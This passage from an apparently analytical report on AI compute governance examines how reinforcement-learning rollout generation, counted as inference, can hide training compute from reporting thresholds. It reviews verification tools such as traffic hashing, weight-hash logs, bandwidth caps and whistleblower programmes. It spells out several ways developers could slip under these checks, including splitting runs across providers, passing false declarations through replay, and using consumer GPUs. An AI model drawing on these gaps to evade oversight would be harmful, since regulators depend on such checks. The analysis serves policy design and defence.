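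### Splitting a run across providers

Rules that limit training also need to account for developers who split a run among several companies. Seferis and Fist argue that overseers could detect this if each cloud provider classified its own jobs and reported the large training ones. The providers or a central body could then add up each customer's compute and compare the total with the threshold.

The argument works well if every piece of the run is a training job. Ansari describes how the research organisation RAND analysed BLOOM, a language model whose training took 5.8 × 10²³ operations. In theory, a developer could divide that training into 58 jobs of 10²² operations each. Each job would still compute gradients, so its host could recognise it as training, and the reports would add up to the original total.

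The pieces remain recognisable even if they rarely communicate. In INTELLECT-1, an earlier model trained over the internet, machines synchronised only once every 38 minutes, according to *Distributed and Decentralised Training*. They computed gradients between those exchanges, and an on-site sensor could detect that computation.

With rollouts, the argument fails when the providers classify their jobs. Suppose a reinforcement learning run takes the same 5.8 × 10²³ operations and generation accounts for 57 per cent of them. The company that hosts the learner reports about 2.5 × 10²³. The companies that host the workers correctly classify their computation as inference and report nothing. The central body adds up the reports correctly but gets less than half the real total. If the threshold were 5 × 10²³, the run would appear well below it.

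Rahman and Tajdari worry about customers who disguise training, but a rollout job can cause the same failure without any disguise. Better gradient detection would not help. If the providers also reported inference jobs, most reports would cover ordinary commercial serving.

*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) points out that newer methods may let developers train frontier models on smaller groups of machines in many places, while many proposals assume that this training requires large clusters that governments can find. Rollout generation is particularly easy to spread out.

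President Biden's Executive Order 14110 called for US cloud companies to report when foreign customers used their services to train large models. Reporting depended on the provider's judgement, and a company that hosted only rollout workers might not have realised that it had anything to report. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

### Is the line between training and inference still usable?

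In his April paper, Ansari warns that the distinction between training and inference may stop being a reliable basis for rules. Models can solve harder problems by doing more computation during inference, and fine-tuning is becoming more powerful. Some models use only part of their network for each token, which makes it less clear what computation to count. Classifiers can currently separate training from inference, but Ansari expects this to become harder if the two become technically more alike.

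Ansari's September paper examines 20 ways to govern inference directly. Fifteen already have a technical basis in commercial products, but he finds none of them adequate against a capable state that runs the model itself. He also notes that monitoring individual requests intrudes more on users' privacy than monitoring a training run does.

Rollouts strengthen the case against the boundary, but for a different reason. Using more computation to answer a customer's question may improve a finished model's answer but leaves its weights unchanged, whereas rollout generation supplies the data for a lasting change to the weights. Because rollout generation is computationally inference, a classifier can put it on the wrong side of the boundary without any further technical change.

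The argument for keeping the boundary starts with the fact that generating rollouts doesn't change a model unless a learner trains on them. The detectors described earlier recognise training well under ordinary conditions. An inspector who found every learner could enforce a ban on all training without classifying any rollouts.

Limits on unmonitored hardware would also make a large learner hard to hide. Running at half their peak speed, 16 H100s would need nearly two and a half years to perform the 6 × 10²³ learner operations in the example. Rollout workers elsewhere could not shorten that time, because the learner would still have to perform all the updates.

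The boundary is much less useful for a threshold. An inspector who finds a learner knows that someone is training a model but not how much computation went into generating the data. A regulator could multiply the learner's operations by a standard factor, but the right factor varies between runs, from 1.2 to 4.3 in the simple examples above to 5.5 in INTELLECT-2.

The distinction between training and inference can therefore still help an overseer establish whether someone is changing a model, but it is a poor basis for measuring how much computing the change took. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) relies less on this distinction. In its framework, operators declare their large-scale computing, and inspectors check which models, data and code the operators used.

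## What could overseers check if workers cannot be told apart?

An overseer who cannot recognise a rollout worker from outside can still examine the learner that uses its output, make the operator account for what its machines do, or question the people who run them. Most of the checks below come from proposals for verifying international agreements on AI. Those proposals were designed mainly for pre-training, so the checks' value for rollouts is largely inferred.

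### Watching the learner

The learner still performs the backward passes and optimiser updates that sensors can detect, so monitoring it would show that a training run exists. But the learner may be a small part of the run, and a monitoring scheme might not cover it.

INTELLECT-2 is the best public basis for an estimate. Jaghouar and colleagues report that the workers did 4 to 4.5 times as much computation as the learner, which puts the learner's share of the operations at 18 to 20 per cent. Its share of the GPUs could be much lower, because decoding uses less of a chip's arithmetic capacity than training does. If all the GPUs are of one type,

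learner's share of GPUs = (1 / a) / (1 / a + 4.5 / b)

where a and b are the fractions of peak speed that the learner and the workers reach. If a and b are equal, the share is 18 per cent. If the learner reaches 50 per cent of peak and the workers only 10 per cent, it is about 4 per cent. Those speeds are assumptions and INTELLECT-2 is a single run, so the range is only a rough guide.

The table shows how many GPUs a whole run would need before its learner alone crossed a monitoring threshold. The lower threshold comes from the treaty that Scher, Abecassis and colleagues proposed. The higher one is 2,000 chips, taken as the low end of the "thousands" that Baker and colleagues set as their framework's scope.

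| Threshold for monitoring | GPUs in the whole run if the learner has 18% | If the learner has 4% |
|---|---|---|
| More than 16 H100s | About 90 | About 400 |
| 2,000 chips | About 11,000 | About 47,000 |

The lower threshold would cover the learner in all but small runs, but the higher one could exclude the learner in a run of 10,000 GPUs. Baker and colleagues count chips in many places as one cluster if one organisation controls them, so the whole run would be within their scope. But the overseer would first have to connect the workers to the learner.

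The learner's share of the computation may also shrink. Jaghouar and colleagues expect generation to take up more of it as tasks get harder and fewer attempts succeed. Their system kept requesting attempts until it had a full batch from groups with differing scores, and discarded the rest. If workers did 20 times as much computation as the learner, the learner would do less than 5 per cent of the total.

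An inspector with access to the learner could confirm that it is training. Because the trajectories have to arrive there, the inspector could also count them and estimate the computation that produced them. That estimate would be too low if it included only the trajectories used for updates, so the inspector would also need records of the discarded attempts.

None of this helps if the overseer cannot inspect the site where the learner runs. Developers may also spread the learner over several sites. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) warns that better decentralised training would make it hard to tell how large the effective cluster is.

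### Checking declared work against recorded traffic

Another approach starts with the operator's own account of what each machine does. The overseer then checks a sample of these declarations against evidence that the operator could not have changed afterwards. The 2026 design by Cankaya and colleagues collects that evidence at the data centre's boundary:

1. All traffic between the site and the outside, including the company's other data centres, passes through a gateway device.
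2. The device computes a hash of each portion of the data, which is a short code that changes if the data does. It sends only the hashes to the overseer.
3. The operator stores the data itself.
4. The overseer later picks hashes at random and challenges the operator to produce the data behind them.
5. A secure facility checks that the data matches the hashes and repeats the computation that the operator declared.

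The overseer doesn't see the data, and the operator can't substitute invented data later because its hash would differ. The two sides don't need to trust the same processor. A passive splitter on the optical fibre gives the operator a copy of everything that goes to the overseer, so the operator can confirm that only hashes leave.

Random challenges can find a small share of false records. If a fraction p of the records is false and the overseer makes k challenges, the chance of picking at least one false record is

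1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

With p at 0.1 per cent and k at 3,200, this is 1 − 0.999³²⁰⁰, or about 96 per cent. The total number of records does not affect the result, so 3,200 challenges would also suffice at a much busier site with the same share of false records.

A few rollout workers at a large site could account for much less than 0.1 per cent of the records. If one record in 100,000 were false, 3,200 challenges would have a 3 per cent chance of finding one, and raising that to 96 per cent would take about 320,000 challenges. The overseer can improve the odds by sampling incoming data in proportion to its size. Suppose a site has 999 serving machines that each receive 30 megabytes of requests in 20 minutes, and one rollout worker that receives a full 64-gigabyte copy of the weights. The weights then make up about two thirds of the incoming data. If the worker received a 0.3-gigabyte adapter instead,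 the adapter would make up 1 per cent, and about 320 challenges would have a 96 per cent chance of picking part of it.

Finding the weights is useful because repeating the computation doesn't reveal its purpose. Suppose an operator declares that a group of machines answers customers' mathematics questions, when all the questions come from the company's own training program. The overseer challenges one of the answers. The operator supplies the question, the answer and the model, and the secure facility runs the model and gets the same answer. The declaration passes because the machine did run that model on that question, and the calculation is the same no matter who asked the question or what happened to the answer.

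The rest of the traffic record could still expose the false declaration. An answer can be reproduced exactly only with the version of the weights that generated it, so the operator would have to declare every new version. If new weights arrived every 20 minutes, the operator would be declaring 72 versions a day for a supposed customer service. The outgoing files might also contain 16 scored attempts at each question, which few customers would want. The secure facility could test for these features without showing the text to the overseer, although Cankaya and colleagues leave the design of such tests to others.

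The files' destination would be better evidence, but the hashes cover only the content of the messages, so the overseer would need a separate log of addresses. If the learner's site had the same kind of gateway, the overseer could also look for a file that left one site and arrived at the other. A match would come close to proving that the text became training data, and it would distinguish rollouts from model evaluation, which also needs frequent new weights. But ordinary repackaging of the file would change its hash and prevent a match.

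The design also depends on guards or inspectors to ensure that the site has no other connection. Cankaya and colleagues have not yet tested it in hardware, though they expect a demonstration to cost about as much as a small engineering team for a few months. They also warn that GPUs do not always produce the same numbers twice, so the replay has to tolerate small differences. They estimate that a fully used cluster of 200,000 GPUs could leak about 40 megabits per second within that tolerance. Copying a one-terabyte model at that rate would take a little over two days, but trajectories are so small that the leak could carry the output of about 300 workers like the one in the earlier examples.

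### Logging which version of a model is running

An overseer who only wants to know how often a model changes could have the inference engine log a hash of the weights each time it loads them, instead of recording all traffic. The overseer would then count the distinct hashes and compare the total with what the operator declared. The INTELLECT-2 workers already computed such a hash to check that their downloads were complete.

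| System | Time between versions | New versions per day |
|---|---|---|
| Typical commercial model in 2025, by Cursor's account | Months | Almost none |
| Cursor's Composer | About 5 hours | Up to 5 |
| ECHO-2, longest workable interval tested | About 2¼ hours | About 11 |
| Cursor's Tab | 1.5 to 2 hours | Up to 12–16 |
| INTELLECT-2 | About 22 minutes | About 65 |
| grail | About 6 minutes | About 240 |

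The number of model versions does not reliably distinguish rollout generation from ordinary serving, because Tab could change more often than the model in an ECHO-2 run. Overseers would learn more by comparing the log with the company's declaration. If a company says that it serves a finished model but the log contains 65 versions from one day, overseers could ask it to explain the mismatch. Cursor could avoid a mismatch by declaring that it trains on its customers' requests.

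A hash log would also help distinguish a training run from a company hosting customised models, which encrypted traffic leaves ambiguous. The company may load adapters all day, but the same hashes will recur whenever the same customers return, while in a training run nearly every hash is new. The log cannot show how much a model has changed, because changing a single weight gives a completely different hash. To confirm that two files are successive versions of one policy, a secure facility would have to compare the weights and find that nearly all are identical.

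The overseer also needs assurance that the machine used the model version in the log. TOPLOC could provide some. INTELLECT-2's validators used it to check volunteers' work by rerunning their text through the model. Jaghouar and colleagues report that TOPLOC works across different GPUs and ways of dividing a model among them, and that it detects altered or lower-precision models. The validators also checked whether the chosen tokens fit the model's probabilities, in case a worker had generated the text with a smaller model. They usually finished within a minute because they examined only a random part of each submission.

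TOPLOC would be harder to use for oversight than it was in INTELLECT-2, where the developer was checking strangers' machines and already had the weights. An overseer would be checking the developer, who would have to supply every version of the weights to a secure facility. The check might also fail to separate neighbouring versions of a policy, since these differ in only 1 or 2 per cent of their weights and a test that tolerates differences between GPUs might accept both. Exact replay would be stricter. Cankaya and colleagues note that it is already possible with the same hardware, software and batch size, and that DeepSeek has released software intended to make results independent of the batch. For a system like AReaL, which changes the weights in the middle of an answer, the log would also have to include the token at which each new version took over.

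The most ambitious form of logging would use the AI chips themselves. Baker and colleagues describe chips that sign a certificate for each result, stating which model and input produced a piece of text, or which code and data produced a trained model. If a worker's certificate listed a trajectory as output and the learner's listed it as training data, together they would show that the worker had generated rollouts. A log from the worker alone would not show what its output was for, because a machine that evaluates each version of a model would log the same hashes. Such chips would also need much better security than current ones. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities in 2024 in its own and AMD's versions of the relevant technology, and designers often can't fix a flaw in a chip after it is made.

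### Limits on bandwidth

The limit that Scher and Thiergart propose on the outside connections of 128-chip groups would spare overseers from having to determine what each group is doing. They illustrate it with Llama 3.1, a Meta model with 405 billion parameters. If many groups trained it together in the usual way, each would have to send 812 gigabytes of gradients every 6.2 seconds and receive the same amount:

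812 GB / 6.2 seconds ≈ 131 GB per second

The text for inference needs only about 85 kilobytes per second, 1.5 million times less than training. Newer training methods narrow the gap by exchanging gradients less often and compressing them. Scher and Thiergart assume that these methods could reduce training traffic 10,000-fold, to about 13 megabytes per second. They suggest a limit of 1 megabit per second (125 kilobytes per second) in each direction, which would slow even this kind of training about a hundredfold. They present the number as an illustration, not a recommendation for a real agreement.

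A rollout worker's output fits within the limit. At the decoding speed that Scher and Thiergart use, a group of 128 chips would generate about 8,000 tokens per second. At eight bytes per token, including its probability, the trajectories would need 64 kilobytes per second, about half the limit.

The incoming weights are harder to fit. The table uses the 32-billion-parameter policy from the earlier examples and compares each delivery time with the longest workable interval in the ECHO-2 tests.

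| What the group receives | Size | Time at 1 Mbit/s | Arrives within 2¼ hours? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full copy | 64 GB | 5.9 days | No |
| Delta with 2% of values | 3.8 GB | 8.4 hours | No |
| Compressed delta, if grail's savings carry over | 0.5 GB | 1.1 hours | Yes |
| Adapter | 0.3 GB | 40 minutes | Yes |

The limit would therefore stop some rollout systems and allow others, including some designed only to save bandwidth. It would restrict larger models more. With the same compression, a delta for a 405-billion-parameter model would be about 6 gigabytes and take 14 hours to send. Whether that is too slow depends on how much policy lag the training method tolerates.

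Commercial users would also need a way to load models, since a full copy of Llama 3.1 would take 75 days at 1 megabit per second. Scher and Thiergart suggest a physical switch that restores the fast connection periodically, for example every 48 hours. A rollout worker could receive a full copy of the policy each time. If the learner made an update every 27 minutes, as in some of the ECHO-2 runs, the worker's copy would be about 107 updates old by the next reconnection. Training diverged at a lag of 11 in the ECHO-2 tests, but one other method reportedly remained stable at 128. The overseer could log a hash of whatever the group loads at each reconnection, and would then at least know that the model kept changing.

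O'Gara and colleagues describe two ways to build similar restrictions into hardware. In a "fixed set", each chip can communicate at high speed only with a predefined group. With an "adjustable cap", chips check each other's identities and block connections beyond a number that a regulator sets. Both would hinder a large learner, which needs many closely connected chips, but would do little about rollout workers, because a worker needs only enough chips to hold the model and exchanges almost nothing with other workers.

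### People and paperwork

Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent layers of verification. Three are technical: security features in chips, devices that record network traffic, and sensors that measure physical quantities such as power. The other three are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence work. For rollouts, these last three have an advantage over any sensor because they can draw on people who know what the text is for, such as the engineer who connected an inference cluster to a learner.

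In the proposed whistleblower programme, employees could confidentially see some of what their employer had declared, so they could notice false statements. They would meet the overseer's staff regularly in person, which would make it harder for the employer to block reports. Anonymous reporting and financial rewards could encourage them to come forward. To protect trade secrets, interviewers would ask only agreed questions, which could include whether any learner trains on the output of a particular service. These measures need no new hardware, so governments could introduce them sooner than the technical layers.

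Large AI projects involve many people who might talk. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, Meta 529 to Llama 3 and Google DeepMind 1,254 to Gemini. But only some of them would know how particular machines were used. Staff at a company that rents out machines may know only that a customer is running vLLM. If a developer rented workers from five such companies, perhaps none of their employees could tell that the jobs were part of a training run. The useful witnesses would mostly work for the developer. Baker and colleagues caution that a government could restrict a secret project to a few carefully chosen people, and that automation may reduce the number of staff an AI project needs.

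Interviewers can use paper records to decide what to ask. Under a chain-of-custody scheme, inspectors would check the location and owner of randomly chosen chips from manufacture to destruction. This could reveal a gap in the developer's account, though it would not show what any chip computes. If a developer controls 10,000 chips and declares a learner with 1,000, an inspector can ask what the other 9,000 do. Invoices could reveal similar gaps for rented machines. Baker and colleagues regard financial audits as supporting evidence only, since companies can forge documents, but forgery is riskier when an employee might report it.

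They argue that whistleblowing and chain of custody could still work if a developer divided its work among fairly small clusters, whereas inspections that search for large hidden data centres would become less effective. For chain of custody, this depends on how many chips someone can hold before the scheme applies, since they suggest that people with only a few could be exempt. They also expect that chips manufacturers have already sold will be difficult to trace.

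### Machines outside the monitored sites

The technical checks assume that the overseer knows where the machines are and can control something at each site, such as a gateway, a log or a cable. But a rollout worker may be a gaming computer in someone's home, or a machine that a small company lends out when it isn't using it.

A series on "flexible hardware-enabled guarantees" proposes a secure processor beside each AI chip that could prove how the chip is used. In *Part III* of the series, Aarne and Petrie (2025) suggest combining this with a register of data-centre chips and a census of existing ones, but they think governments could probably exempt consumer GPUs. They argue that there are too few of these GPUs for anyone to gather a huge stock unnoticed, and that training a very powerful model across many home computers is unlikely ever to be feasible.

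That argument is stronger for the learner than for the workers. The computers generating rollouts do not need fast connections to each other and can have different owners. In the treaty example from the previous section, the workers did 8 × 10²³ operations. About 1,000 H100s could do this in 90 days if they reached 10 per cent of their peak speed in decoding. If a consumer card managed a quarter as much, which is a guess, it would take about 4,000 of them. A single company buying that many would be conspicuous, but thousands of people each contributing a card they already had would not be. Nobody has shown that a project can recruit and coordinate so many people, and INTELLECT-2 thanked 18 contributors by name.

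Memory is another obstacle, because the INTELLECT-2 weights take up 62 gigabytes, more than a typical consumer card can hold. Jaghouar and colleagues suggest dividing large models among several consumer machines, but the machines would then have to communicate during generation.

The need to keep weights secret may limit the practice more than hardware does. Aarne and Petrie expect that malicious users of consumer GPUs would rarely obtain the weights of a powerful model, because developers would protect them. A rollout network gives a copy of the weights to every worker, or at least every group of workers that shares a model, so a company that wants to keep its weights secret has a strong reason not to use strangers' computers. Projects that plan to publish their model anyway, as INTELLECT-2 did, have much less to lose.

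With hardware licensing, overseers would not need to classify the work. O'Gara and colleagues describe chips that stop working after a set amount of computation unless the owner obtains a new licence. A regulator could then count a rollout worker's operations without knowing their purpose. O'Gara and colleagues expect decentralised training to weaken this approach less than it weakens limits on cluster size. But licensing requires new chips, and Aarne and Petrie consider it impractical to recall the consumer GPUs people already own.

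The learner's own records may be the best way to find these machines. INTELLECT-2 relied on untrusted volunteers, so it had to keep track of them. It removed machines whose work failed its checks, and its coordinating server recorded every active machine. An overseer with access to that server could have listed the workers. A company that uses only its own machines needs fewer checks, but its software still has to track which workers should receive the next version of the weights.
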